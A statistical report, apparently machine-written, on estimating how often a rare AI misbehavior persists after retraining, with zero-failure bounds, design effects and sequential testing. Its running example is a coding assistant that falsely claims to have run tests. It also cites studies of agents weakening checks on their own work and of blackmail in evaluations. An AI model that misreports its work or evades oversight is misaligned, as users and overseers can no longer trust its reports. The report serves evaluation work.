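# Estimating how often a rare AI misbehavior remains after a fix

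## What is being measured after a fix

When an AI model sometimes misbehaves, its developer usually responds with a corrective fix, which is a change to the model (most often further training) meant to remove that misbehavior. The developer then tests the new version, often sees no failures, and has to decide how much that result shows about the residual rate, the probability that the misbehavior still occurs after the fix on a stated distribution of inputs. Statisticians have faced the same kind of problem in other fields. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the accident rate of commercial aircraft, the prevalence of rare diseases and the frequency of faults in high-volume manufacturing as examples.

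This report uses one invented example throughout. In 2% of sessions, a coding assistant tells programmers that it has run their tests when it has not. The developer retrains it, tries the new version in 3,000 sessions and finds no false claims. This is very strong evidence that the retraining reduced the rate, because at the old rate 3,000 sessions would contain about 60 false claims on average, and the chance of seeing none would be below 1 in $10^{26}$. It is much weaker evidence that the failure is gone, because a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would still produce no false claims in 3,000 sessions about 5% of the time. That makes 1 in 1,000 the upper bound, the highest rate still compatible with the results at one-sided 95% confidence (the next section derives it). If programmers open a million sessions a day, the results are compatible with up to about 1,000 false claims a day, though the true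 number may be three, or none.

The example is invented, but the behavior does occur in practice. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research organization Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe "overselling" of success in 1.8% of them. Its definition of overselling includes reporting that tests pass when the transcript contains no test run.

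Clean results also occur in real tests. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking the secret through its running time. The model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test instead. They counted failures over rollouts, where a rollout is one complete sampled response or sequence of actions by the model (one session in the running example). Two thousand rollouts typically showed no failures from either the retrained model or the original, so the test could not establish that the retraining had helped. Telling the two models apart took a few hundred thousand rollouts.

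### Chance enters twice

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore produce an honest report one time and a false one the next. The sessions also vary by chance, because the developer does not control which ones arrive. One might involve a ten-line script and another a large codebase whose tests take an hour.

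Some notation keeps the two apart. Let $x$ be an input, drawn from the target distribution $D$, the population of inputs for which the developer claims the rate (normally, expected real use). Let $y$ be a rollout drawn from the model $M$ given $x$. Let $J(x,y)$ be the verdict of the judge, the person, program or model that labels each rollout: 1 for a failure, 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability of an input, a term from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, is the probability that this one input produces the misbehavior when the model is sampled repeatedly:

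$$p(x) = \Pr_{y \sim M(\cdot \mid x)}[J(x,y)=1].$$

Averaging $p(x)$ over the target distribution gives the residual rate, $r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[p(x)]$. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of an evaluation score along the same line. For a verdict of 0 or 1 the split reads

$$r(1-r) = \operatorname{Var}_x[p(x)] + \mathbb{E}_x[p(x)(1-p(x))],$$

where the variance term measures how much inputs differ from one another and the expectation term measures how much answers to the same input differ. Sampling each input many times averages away the differences between answers. It does nothing about the differences between inputs.

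This matters for how the developer uses 3,000 rollouts. Suppose the true residual rate is 1 in 1,000 because one session in a thousand always fails and the rest never do. If the developer runs 3,000 different sessions, there is about a 5% chance that none of them is a failing one. If the developer runs 300 different sessions ten times each, that chance is about 74%. If every session instead carried the same small risk, the two designs would be equally likely to catch a failure, but the developer does not know in advance which case applies.

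A model's answers to the same request can also differ widely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. Using greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The two figures for each model are not directly comparable, because a single bad answer in 10,000 is enough for a request to count toward the second. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would also add, on average, one false alarm per request. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat one safe answer as proof that an input is safe.

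### Three questions a clean test might seem to answer

*How often does the failure occur in real use?* This is the residual rate itself,

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[p(x)].$$

The 3,000 clean sessions are direct evidence of how often the misbehavior still occurs, provided that they resemble real sessions and that the judge catches false claims when they occur. The next four sections cover the number of runs, repeated attempts, judge errors and the choice of inputs. The later sections on rare-event methods cover cases where counting would take too many runs.

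The probability of failure on one particular input $x$ is $p(x)$. A developer needs this quantity when a customer sends in the transcript of a bad session and asks whether the fix has eliminated the failure there. Running three thousand different sessions once each gives almost no information about any single session. The section on importance sampling for a given input covers a method that takes less compute than replaying that session hundreds of thousands of times.

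*Does any input at all produce the failure?* In symbols, is

$$\max_{x \in X} p(x) \ge \tau,$$

where $X$ is the set of all possible inputs, including those that real users almost never send, and $\tau$ is some threshold worth caring about? The threshold is necessary. A model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text a probability above zero, so with $\tau$ at zero the answer would nearly always be a trivial yes. Jones and colleagues forecast a related quantity, the worst-query risk, which is the largest elicitation probability among $n$ inputs drawn from a distribution. That is a more modest target than the maximum over $X$, because it concerns only inputs of the kind that the distribution supplies. Hidden triggers, input features that switch on an otherwise absent misbehavior, belong under this question and have a section of their own.

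Three imaginary versions of the retrained assistant show how far the answers can come apart.

| Retrained assistant | Residual rate | Highest elicitation probability | Chance of 3,000 clean sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every session carries a 1-in-1,000 risk | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5% |
| One session in 1,000 always fails, the others never | 0.001 | 1 | 5% |
| One session in 10 million always fails, the others never | 0.0000001 | 1 | 99.97% |

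A test on fresh sessions cannot distinguish the two assistants with a residual rate of 0.001, though one has a diffuse weakness and the other has a specific bug that an engineer could reproduce at will. The assistant that fails in one session in 10 million passes almost every time. It deserves to pass a test of its average rate, but its clean result is almost no evidence about whether a failing input exists.

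### Dispositions and rates

The underlying question is whether the assistant still has the tendency to make false claims. Philosophers call such a tendency a disposition. A glass is fragile even while it stands untouched on a shelf, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) notes more generally that an object can be disposed to behave in a way it never actually does. On the simplest analysis, an object has a disposition if it *would* behave that way in the right circumstances. A well-known counterexample is a fragile glass wrapped in packing material, which does not break when struck, though most people would still call it fragile. The packing masks the disposition without removing it (some philosophers dispute this, and hold that the wrapped glass is only disposed to break when struck *without* its packing). Retraining might likewise mask the assistant's tendency,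 or it might remove it, and the developer cannot tell which from a count of failures.

The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman give an account closer to measurement, in which an object is disposed to do something in certain circumstances if it would do it in a suitable proportion of the possible cases. Dispositions therefore come in degrees. An assistant that fails in 1 session in 100,000 is more disposed to fail than one that never does, whether or not anyone has seen it fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main difficulty is that nobody has a clear, non-arbitrary way to measure proportions among infinitely many possible cases. An evaluator avoids this difficulty by choosing to weight the cases by the target distribution, so the resulting number applies only to that distribution.

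A disposition can survive training at a rate too low to see, partly because training minimizes expected loss, which is an average over many examples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this leaves models prone to highly undesirable outputs on a small subset of rare inputs. A failure in 1 session in 100,000 hardly moves the average, and it rarely turns up in the samples a developer would use for further training. Reichherzer and colleagues estimated failure rates of about that size in retrained models.

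### What has to be settled before there is a rate

The residual rate is undefined until the developer specifies the failure, the judge, the target distribution and the sampling settings. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

The measured failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Under Transluce's rubric, "the tests should pass" is not overselling because it is clearly labelled as an expectation, but a false "all tests pass" counts even if the assistant corrects it three turns later. Another evaluator could reasonably choose differently on both. The rate also depends on the unit of counting, since a session with five false claims can count as one failure or five, depending on whether the evaluator counts sessions or claims.

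The measured rate depends on the judge. Transluce used a language model as judge and had it mark "tough calls", transcripts that would get each verdict about half the time if judged repeatedly. The verdict on such a transcript is partly a matter of chance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, freezes the grading instructions for each misbehavior before measuring it and describes its rates as outputs of that fixed procedure. That description is accurate, because the test measures the rate according to a particular judge, and estimating the true rate takes further work.

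Williams and colleagues' target distribution was ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models. They excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with file attachments, and they claim their estimates only for the traffic they included. Small differences in which users are included can change an estimate a lot. In Transluce's data on monitor evasion, where an agent weakens the checks on its own work, a single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases.

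Sampling settings are the easiest of the four to overlook. A model's temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses greedy decoding for its open-weight models, which means the model always takes the most probable next token and only the choice of prompt is random. The resulting rate is well defined, but it applies to a model run that way. Suppose the coding assistant runs in production with ordinary random sampling and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of misbehaving in every session. A greedy test could easily show no failures, however many sessions the developer tried. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against adjusting the temperature merely to make results less noisy, and Wang notes that doing so changes the average score as well as the noise. The test should use the settings that users will get.

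In full, the residual rate is $r(M, s, D, J)$, where $s$ is the sampling settings and $J$ includes the definition of failure. Some papers use a shorter form. For example, *PosteriorBench* (2026) starts from a distribution $p$ over transcripts and writes the rate as $p(S)$, where $S$ is the event that a transcript shows the behavior. This rate still depends on all four choices.

### How low is low enough

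A rate becomes a number of incidents only when someone multiplies it by volume. Over $N$ sessions the expected number of failures is

$$F = N \times r.$$

At a million sessions a day, the upper bound of 1 in 1,000 means up to 1,000 false claims a day. For an internal tool with 200 sessions a day, the same test result means up to one every five days on average, which a small team might accept. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, which averages one harmful output a day. Some days would have none, since the chance of at least one harmful output on a given day is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{10^6}$, or about 63%.

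The number of acceptable failures depends on their severity. A false "tests pass" after a typo correction in a help file wastes a few minutes. The same claim after a change to login security may leave a live product vulnerable. Transluce's severity criteria separate the two cases on these grounds. If the developer can accept $F_{\max}$ failures of a given kind over $N$ sessions, the tolerable rate is $F_{\max}/N$. Accepting ten trivial false claims a day over a million daily sessions gives a tolerable rate of 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower than what the clean run established. For a false claim that conceals the loss of a production database, the developer might accept one case in ten years, or about 3.65 billion sessions at this volume, which puts the tolerable rate below 3 in 10 billion. Because these tolerances differ so much, each kind of failure needs its own rate and tolerance.

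Tests are usually far smaller than the use they are meant to predict. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with deployments that may handle billions of queries a day. Even a very large test can miss a failure that is rare but grave. Williams and colleagues, who worked with about 1.3 million conversations, consider a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. They acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million would probably miss it. The chance of catching it is about 10%.

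## How many test runs a given bound needs

The bound of 1 in 1,000 for the coding assistant comes from a short calculation. Suppose the developer draws $n$ sessions independently from the target distribution and runs each one once. If the residual rate is $r$, a session is clean with probability $1-r$, and all $n$ are clean with probability $(1-r)^n$. That probability falls as $r$ rises. The upper bound is the rate at which it reaches 5%:

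$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 3,000 sessions this gives 0.000998, or about 1 in 1,000.

Taking logarithms gives a version that anyone can do in their head. The logarithm of 0.05 is about $-2.996$, and for small rates $\ln(1-r)$ is very close to $-r$, so

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some were claiming zero deaths in their series of operations. They recommend the rule for more than 30 cases. Its bound is always slightly too high; with 30 cases, it gives 10%, while the true bound is 9.5%.

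| Bound to establish | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence | Clean runs needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

A bound ten times tighter requires ten times as many runs, while raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more. A report still has to state the confidence level next to the bound. A guide to reliability tests from the standards body ASTM lists 99%, 95%, 90% and 63.2% as commonly used values. At 63.2%, a bound of 1 in 1,000 requires only 1,000 runs without a failure, but a model that fails once in 1,000 runs on average would pass that test 37% of the time.

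To show that a failure happens less than once in $N$ sessions, the developer needs about $3N$ sessions without one. The tolerance for a false claim that conceals the loss of a production database is one case in ten years, so the developer would need about thirty years' worth of sessions at full traffic without such a claim. Self-driving cars raise the same difficulty. Kalra and Paddock estimate in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating the cars' reliability on deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Existing test fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to drive that far.

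The 95% describes the procedure for computing the bound. If many developers used this procedure, at most 5% would get a bound below their model's true failure rate. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular assistant's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 sessions. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior belief about the rate (covered in the next section).

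Statistical software can also give a different upper bound for the same test. Most packages report a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When there are no failures, the lower end is zero and no rate can lie below it, so, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* points out, the "95%" interval really has 97.5% confidence. Its upper end is about $3.7/n$, or 1 in 813 for the running example. A developer who wants the one-sided 95% bound can request a two-sided 90% interval and use the upper end.

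Developers usually watch for more than one kind of failure. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining rule-of-three figures compounds their pessimism, so adding a separate bound for each kind exaggerates the total. Suppose the developer finds none of ten kinds of misbehavior in the 3,000 sessions. Adding ten bounds of 1 in 1,000 gives 1 in 100. But the rule can be applied directly to "any of the ten", which also never occurred, so the bound on the total is still 1 in 1,000.

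### When the test finds a few failures

Suppose the developer finds one false claim in the 3,000 sessions. The same reasoning applies, with "no failures" replaced by "at most this many". For $k$ failures in $n$ runs, the upper bound is the rate $r$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i} r^i (1-r)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

This bound is the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. It equals the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$, which statistical software can compute directly. When failures are rare, the bound is close to a constant divided by $n$. The constant is 3.0 for no failures, 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three.

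The same constants appear in industrial standards. *MIL-STD-690D*, a US military standard on sampling plans for failure rates, lists how many hours of testing a component needs to qualify at a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours. At 95% confidence, it requires 299,375 hours with no failures, 474,375 with one and 629,375 with two.

Many evaluations of language models use a simpler formula, the normal approximation, which takes the observed rate $\hat r$ and adds a multiple of its estimated standard error:

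$$\hat r + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}}.$$

(The multiplier is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound and 1.96 for a two-sided interval.) With no failures, $\hat r$ is zero, so the standard error is zero and the formula gives an upper bound of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this happening on real benchmarks, where error bars vanish for models that got every question right or every question wrong. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation for large samples.) A few failures do not repair it:

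| False claims in 3,000 sessions | Observed rate | Clopper-Pearson bound | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.00033 | 0.00158 | 0.00088 |
| 2 | 0.00067 | 0.00210 | 0.00144 |
| 3 | 0.00100 | 0.00258 | 0.00195 |

With one failure, the normal approximation gives a lower bound than the exact method gives with none.

Bowyer and colleagues warn against using the normal approximation on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, and accept that it works with thousands. For rare failures, thousands of runs can still be too few, because the approximation's accuracy depends on the number of failures and hardly at all on the number of runs. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of 3,000 sessions has about a 20% chance of finding no failures or one, and in both cases the normal approximation puts the upper bound below the true rate. The bound is therefore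 wrong about 20% of the time, when it should be wrong at most 5% of the time.

For a single model's score, Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval to Clopper-Pearson, whose intervals are wider on average than they need to be. They tested this with simulated models whose accuracy was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, which is reasonable for a benchmark score but less suited to a safety bound. With no failures in $n$ runs, the one-sided Wilson bound is about $2.7/n$, and a model with exactly that failure rate would produce a clean test 6.7% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The Wilson bound therefore makes the model look slightly safer than the evidence warrants. Clopper-Pearson never exceeds the stated error rate if the runs are independent, which seems to justify a slightly wider interval for a safety claim.

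### Estimating the rate takes more runs than bounding it

A bound shows that failures are rarer than some figure, but not whether the true rate is just below that figure or a thousand times lower. In one comparison, Reichherzer and colleagues sampled each of 49 model-prompt pairs 1,024 times, and 30 of them produced no failures, although much larger samples had found failures in all 49.

To estimate a rate, the developer needs to see failures. The standard error of the observed rate is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$. Dividing by $r$ gives the relative standard error $e$, the typical size of the error as a fraction of the rate itself:

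$$e = \sqrt{\frac{1-r}{nr}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nr}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx \frac{1}{r e^2}.$$

Since $nr$ is the expected number of failures, the precision depends only on how many failures occur in the test. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the developer wants a relative standard error of 0.3. That takes $1/(0.0001 \times 0.09)$, or about 111,000 runs, which would produce about 11 failures. This is nearly four times the 29,956 clean runs that would bound the rate at 1 in 10,000. A relative standard error of 0.1 requires about 100 failures, which takes a million runs.

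Even a relative standard error of 30% is fairly loose. With 11 failures in 111,000 runs, the two-sided 95% interval goes from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 10,000. Reichherzer and colleagues ran one of their retrained models 50,000 times on a coding task and counted five failures, which gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000 and an interval from about 1 in 31,000 to 1 in 4,300. Estimates from a similar number of runs are much more precise when the rate is higher. They cite the system card for OpenAI's o1 model, which reports that a monitor for deception flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. That is about 170 responses, for a relative standard error of about 8%.

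The formula for $n$ contains the rate, which the developer is trying to estimate. The developer can instead fix the number of failures, for example by running sessions until the twelfth false claim, and estimate the rate as $11/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the total number of sessions. Using $12/N$ would be slightly too high, because the test always ends on a failure. The relative error is about 0.3 whatever the rate is. The developer still has to set a maximum number of sessions, since a good enough fix would keep the test running for months.

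### Showing that the rate fell

A developer may only want to know whether the retraining helped. Finding out can be much easier or much harder than establishing a tight bound, depending on how often the old version failed.

If logs from real use have established that the old version made false claims in 2% of sessions, 149 test sessions without a false claim are enough to show at 95% confidence that the fixed version's rate is lower. Showing that its rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about twenty times as many.

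Usually the old rate also comes from a test. Suppose the developer runs the same number of sessions with each version and finds $k$ false claims in total, all from the old one. If the retraining had changed nothing, each false claim would have been equally likely to come from either version, and the chance that all $k$ came from the old one would be about

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k.$$

This is a simple case of Fisher's exact test, which Bowyer and colleagues describe as valid at any sample size, though often overcautious. Four failures before the fix and none after give a chance of 6.25%, just above the usual 5% threshold, and five give 3.1%. In the running example, with about 60 false claims before the fix and none after, the chance is about 1 in $10^{18}$.

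With no failures in either version, $k$ is zero and the chance is 1, so the test provides no evidence of improvement. Both rates are probably below 1 in 1,000, but the retraining could have cut the rate from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in a million, or raised it from 1 in a million to 1 in 2,000. A developer who looks only at the new version's test could easily miss this, because a successful fix would produce the same result.

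The old version has to fail at least five times in its own test. To have a 90% chance of that, the developer needs enough sessions to expect about eight failures. That takes 400 sessions with each version if the old rate is 2%, and 80,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. These figures assume that the fix works completely. If it only halves the rate, the developer has to tell two similar rates apart, and an 80% chance of detecting the change takes about 54 failures across the two versions. At an old rate of 1 in 1,000, this is about 36,000 sessions with each version.

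Reichherzer and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting retraining as an improvement only when the separate 95% intervals for the original and retrained models no longer overlapped. Two rates can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap a little, so a direct test of the difference would have needed somewhat fewer rollouts.

Running both versions on the same inputs can also help. Bowyer and colleagues note that this lets the effects of individual questions cancel out. A paired analysis uses only the inputs on which exactly one version failed and checks whether the old version failed on most of them. It leaves out inputs on which both versions failed, because those failures provide no information about the fix.

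### Choosing a test that a good model can pass

The zero-failure test is the cheapest way to establish a bound, but it often rejects models that meet the requirement. Suppose the developer requires a rate below 1 in 1,000 and plans 2,995 sessions with no failures allowed. An assistant with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 is twice as good as it needs to be. It passes with probability

$$(1-0.0005)^{2995} \approx 0.22.$$

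The assistant fails the test almost four times out of five. It would need a true misbehavior rate of about 1 in 28,000 to have a 90% chance of passing.

The remedy is to run more sessions and allow a few failures. Reliability engineers usually plan such tests this way, and the ASTM guide describes plans with a sample size and a maximum number of failures. The plans below all establish a bound of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, but they differ in how often a good model passes.

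| False claims allowed | Sessions | Pass rate if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 47% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 67% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 79% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 46% | 87% | 99% |
| 12 | 19,439 | 82% | over 99% | over 99% |

The right plan depends on how often the developer expects the model to make false claims. If retraining probably brought the rate down to around 1 in 10,000, a plan that allows one false claim needs about 1,750 more sessions than the zero-failure test and raises the chance of passing from 74% to 92%. If the rate is probably close to 1 in 2,000, the model is unlikely to pass any test with few sessions, and the developer may prefer to improve it first.

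If the plan allows one failure and the test finds one, the developer can conclude that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The developer should still read the transcript, because a single real failure often shows what went wrong. The developer also has to choose the number of allowed failures before the test starts. Someone who plans for none, finds one and then extends the test to 4,742 sessions has a higher chance of passing a bad model than someone who fixed the number in advance (the next section deals with repeated testing).

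### Many rollouts of the same input

All of these figures assume that every run is an independent draw from the target distribution. Many tests don't meet this assumption. For example, a developer might write 100 prompts, run each one 100 times, find no failures in 10,000 rollouts and report a bound of 3 in 10,000. That bound is too low because, as the previous section showed, repeating a prompt doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between prompts.

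Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They measure it with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. In the notation of the previous section, where $p(x)$ is the elicitation probability of an input,

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_x[p(x)]}{r(1-r)}.$$

If every input carries the same risk, $\rho$ is 0. If some inputs always fail and the others never do, it is 1. With $m$ rollouts per input, the variance of the measured rate is larger than for independent runs by a factor called the design effect,

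$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

For 100 rollouts per prompt and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is $1 + 99 \times 0.5 = 50.5$. The 10,000 rollouts then provide about as much information as 198 independent ones, so the bound rises from 0.03% to about 1.5%.

Suppose 1 input in 100 fails half the time and the others never fail, so that the residual rate is 0.5% and $\rho$ is very close to 0.5. With 10,000 independent sessions, a clean test would be practically impossible. With 100 prompts run 100 times each, the test comes out clean whenever none of the 100 prompts is a bad one, which happens about 37% of the time. The design effect equates this test to 198 independent runs, which would also come out clean about 37% of the time at the same rate. The agreement won't always be this good, because the design effect is a formula for variances, not for the probability of zero failures.

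$\rho$ varies widely between tests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it on two benchmarks whose problems come in groups. It was about 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, where many math problems share a template, and about 0.037 on SWE-bench Verified, where programming tasks come from 12 code repositories. Drawing 100 math problems from 10 templates instead of 100 templates raised the score's standard deviation from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points. Error bars meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 51% of the time when they ignored the grouping. Even a small $\rho$ matters when the groups are large. At 0.037, 100 prompts with 100 rollouts each would give only as much information as about 2,100 independent runs.

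Runs can also be grouped by shared users, codebases or prompt templates, so running each prompt only once doesn't guarantee independence. If the coding assistant's 3,000 sessions all came from 30 repositories, they would provide less information than 3,000 independent sessions.

After a clean test, the developer cannot estimate $\rho$ from the results because all the verdicts are 0. With no variance between inputs or within them, the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. The value must come from other data. Qiu estimated it from a pilot sample or from earlier systems' results and used it to widen the error bars. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for average scores. The correction worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage stayed at 76% to 85% in the more concentrated designs. This is worrying for safety tests, which often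 measure whether any of several attempts fails.

The old version of the model can serve as a pilot for estimating $\rho$ because it failed often enough to measure, but the fix may have changed $\rho$ along with the failure rate. Retraining could remove the failures that were spread thinly over all sessions and leave a few inputs that still fail nearly every time. The correlation would then be much higher, and a bound based on the old value would be too low.

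Counting inputs instead of rollouts gives a bound that doesn't require a value of $\rho$. An input counts as bad if any of its $m$ rollouts fails. If 100 independently drawn prompts are each run 100 times and none is bad, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share of inputs that would show a failure in 100 rollouts. An input is at least as likely to fail once or more in 100 rollouts as it is to fail in a single rollout, so the residual rate is also at most about 3%. This bound is a hundred times weaker than the 0.03% that the developer first reported, but it holds however the failures are distributed. By the same logic, the 3.13 million responses that Angell and colleagues collected from each model are very informative about the 313 harmful requests they used, but they guarantee no more about harmful requests in general than 313 independent tests would.

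For a fixed number of rollouts, then, the best design for measuring the residual rate is to run as many different inputs as possible, once each. Repeats make sense when inputs are expensive. If setting up a new test environment costs as much as $c$ rollouts, a standard result from survey sampling gives the most economical number of rollouts per environment as

$$m = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

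With $c = 50$, this is about 7 repeats when $\rho = 0.5$ and about 36 when $\rho = 0.037$. A developer with no estimate of $\rho$ should stay near the lower figure, because with too many repeats a clean result may reflect only a lucky choice of environments.

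## Repeated fixes, reused tests and earlier evidence

The calculations so far ignore what happened before each test. When developers test a fix, they already have a file of sessions in which the old version failed, have probably trained on some of them, and may be on their fourth attempt. This history can make a test with no failures misleading, but it can also provide evidence that the failure count leaves out.

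### Replaying the sessions that failed

Suppose the old coding assistant made false claims in 60 of 3,000 sessions, and the developer trained the new version on corrected copies of those 60. If the new version still makes false claims when some of those sessions are replayed, 60 runs are enough to show that the fix has failed. If it makes none, the developer has learned little about other sessions. Perhaps 57 of the failures came from test suites that time out, and three came from unrelated, unusual causes. Retraining might fix the timeout failures everywhere but fix the unusual ones only in the three sessions it included. All 60 replays would then be clean, while about 1 in 1,000 new sessions would still contain false claims from other unusual causes. Rerunning all 3,000 original sessions would not help much, because the old version had already behaved well in the other 2,940.

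Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training the company's Claude model on prompts very similar to an evaluation significantly reduced its rate of blackmail on that evaluation, but did not improve its results on an automated assessment held out of training. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering) warns that developers can also contaminate a test by accident when training examples merely resemble the test cases.

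The developer therefore needs fresh sessions from the target distribution to estimate the residual rate. Removing exact duplicates of the training cases from the test set is not enough. If ten failures came from the same repository, training on nine and testing on the tenth is still close to testing on the training data, so each repository should be used only for training or only for testing.

Replaying failed sessions can make a fix look more effective than it is, even if the developer never trained on those sessions. If every session carries the same 2% risk, the 60 failures were bad luck, and replaying those sessions once with the *old* version would produce about one false claim. A developer who replayed them only with the new version would see 60 failures drop to one or none and might credit the retraining. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result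 to give a less extreme one the next time.

The size of the effect depends on $\rho$, the intraclass correlation between runs of the same input. For an unchanged model with failure rate $r$, sessions that failed once fail again at an average rate of

$$r + (1-r)\rho.$$

At $r = 0.02$, this is 2% if $\rho$ is 0, 51% if $\rho$ is 0.5 and 100% if $\rho$ is 1. The developer should replay the failed sessions with both versions and compare the two replays. The old version's replay rate also estimates its $\rho$.

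### Retraining until the test comes out clean

Fresh sessions do not solve the problem of repeated attempts. Imagine that the developer tests each retrained version on 1,000 new sessions and releases the first version that makes no false claims. A version with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 passes with probability

$$(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If five retrainings in a row achieve nothing and leave the rate at 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one version passes is

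$$1-(1-0.37)^5 \approx 0.90.$$

Training ten versions side by side and choosing the one that misbehaves least in testing has the same flaw. If all ten are equally bad, there is a 99% chance that at least one passes. A test of 3,000 sessions is harder to pass by luck, but the 5% chance of passing on each attempt still grows to about 23% over five attempts. Littlewood and Wright (1997) point out in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that software would eventually pass if people kept testing it, even if nobody ever repaired it.

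One remedy is to divide the 5% chance of error among all the attempts, including abandoned ones. A developer who allows for five attempts can assign 1% to each, so every version needs 4,603 clean sessions instead of 2,995 to establish a bound of 1 in 1,000. The chance of ever accepting a version with a higher rate is then at most 5%, even if the attempts resemble one another. If the developer cannot say how many attempts there will be, they can assign 2.5% to the first attempt and halve the share for each later one. The first version then needs 3,688 clean sessions, and each later version needs about 693 more than the one before.

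A developer may also watch a single test as it runs and extend it when the result is disappointing. The plans in the previous section establish a bound of 1 in 1,000 if there are no false claims in 2,995 sessions, or at most one false claim in 4,742 sessions. If the developer starts with the first plan and switches to the second after seeing one false claim, a model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Extending the test again to 6,294 sessions and allowing two false claims raises that chance to 9.4%. If the developer could keep extending the test without limit, the model would eventually pass.

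Sequential methods allow for this. A simple one, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, compares two rates that the developer chooses in advance: the rate to rule out, $r_0$, and a lower rate that the fix may have achieved, $r_1$. After $n$ sessions with $k$ false claims, the likelihood ratio is

$$L = \left(\frac{1-r_1}{1-r_0}\right)^{n-k}\left(\frac{r_1}{r_0}\right)^{k}.$$

If the true rate is $r_0$ or higher, the chance that $L$ *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs and however often the developer checks $L$. The developer can therefore stop the test as soon as $L$ reaches 20.

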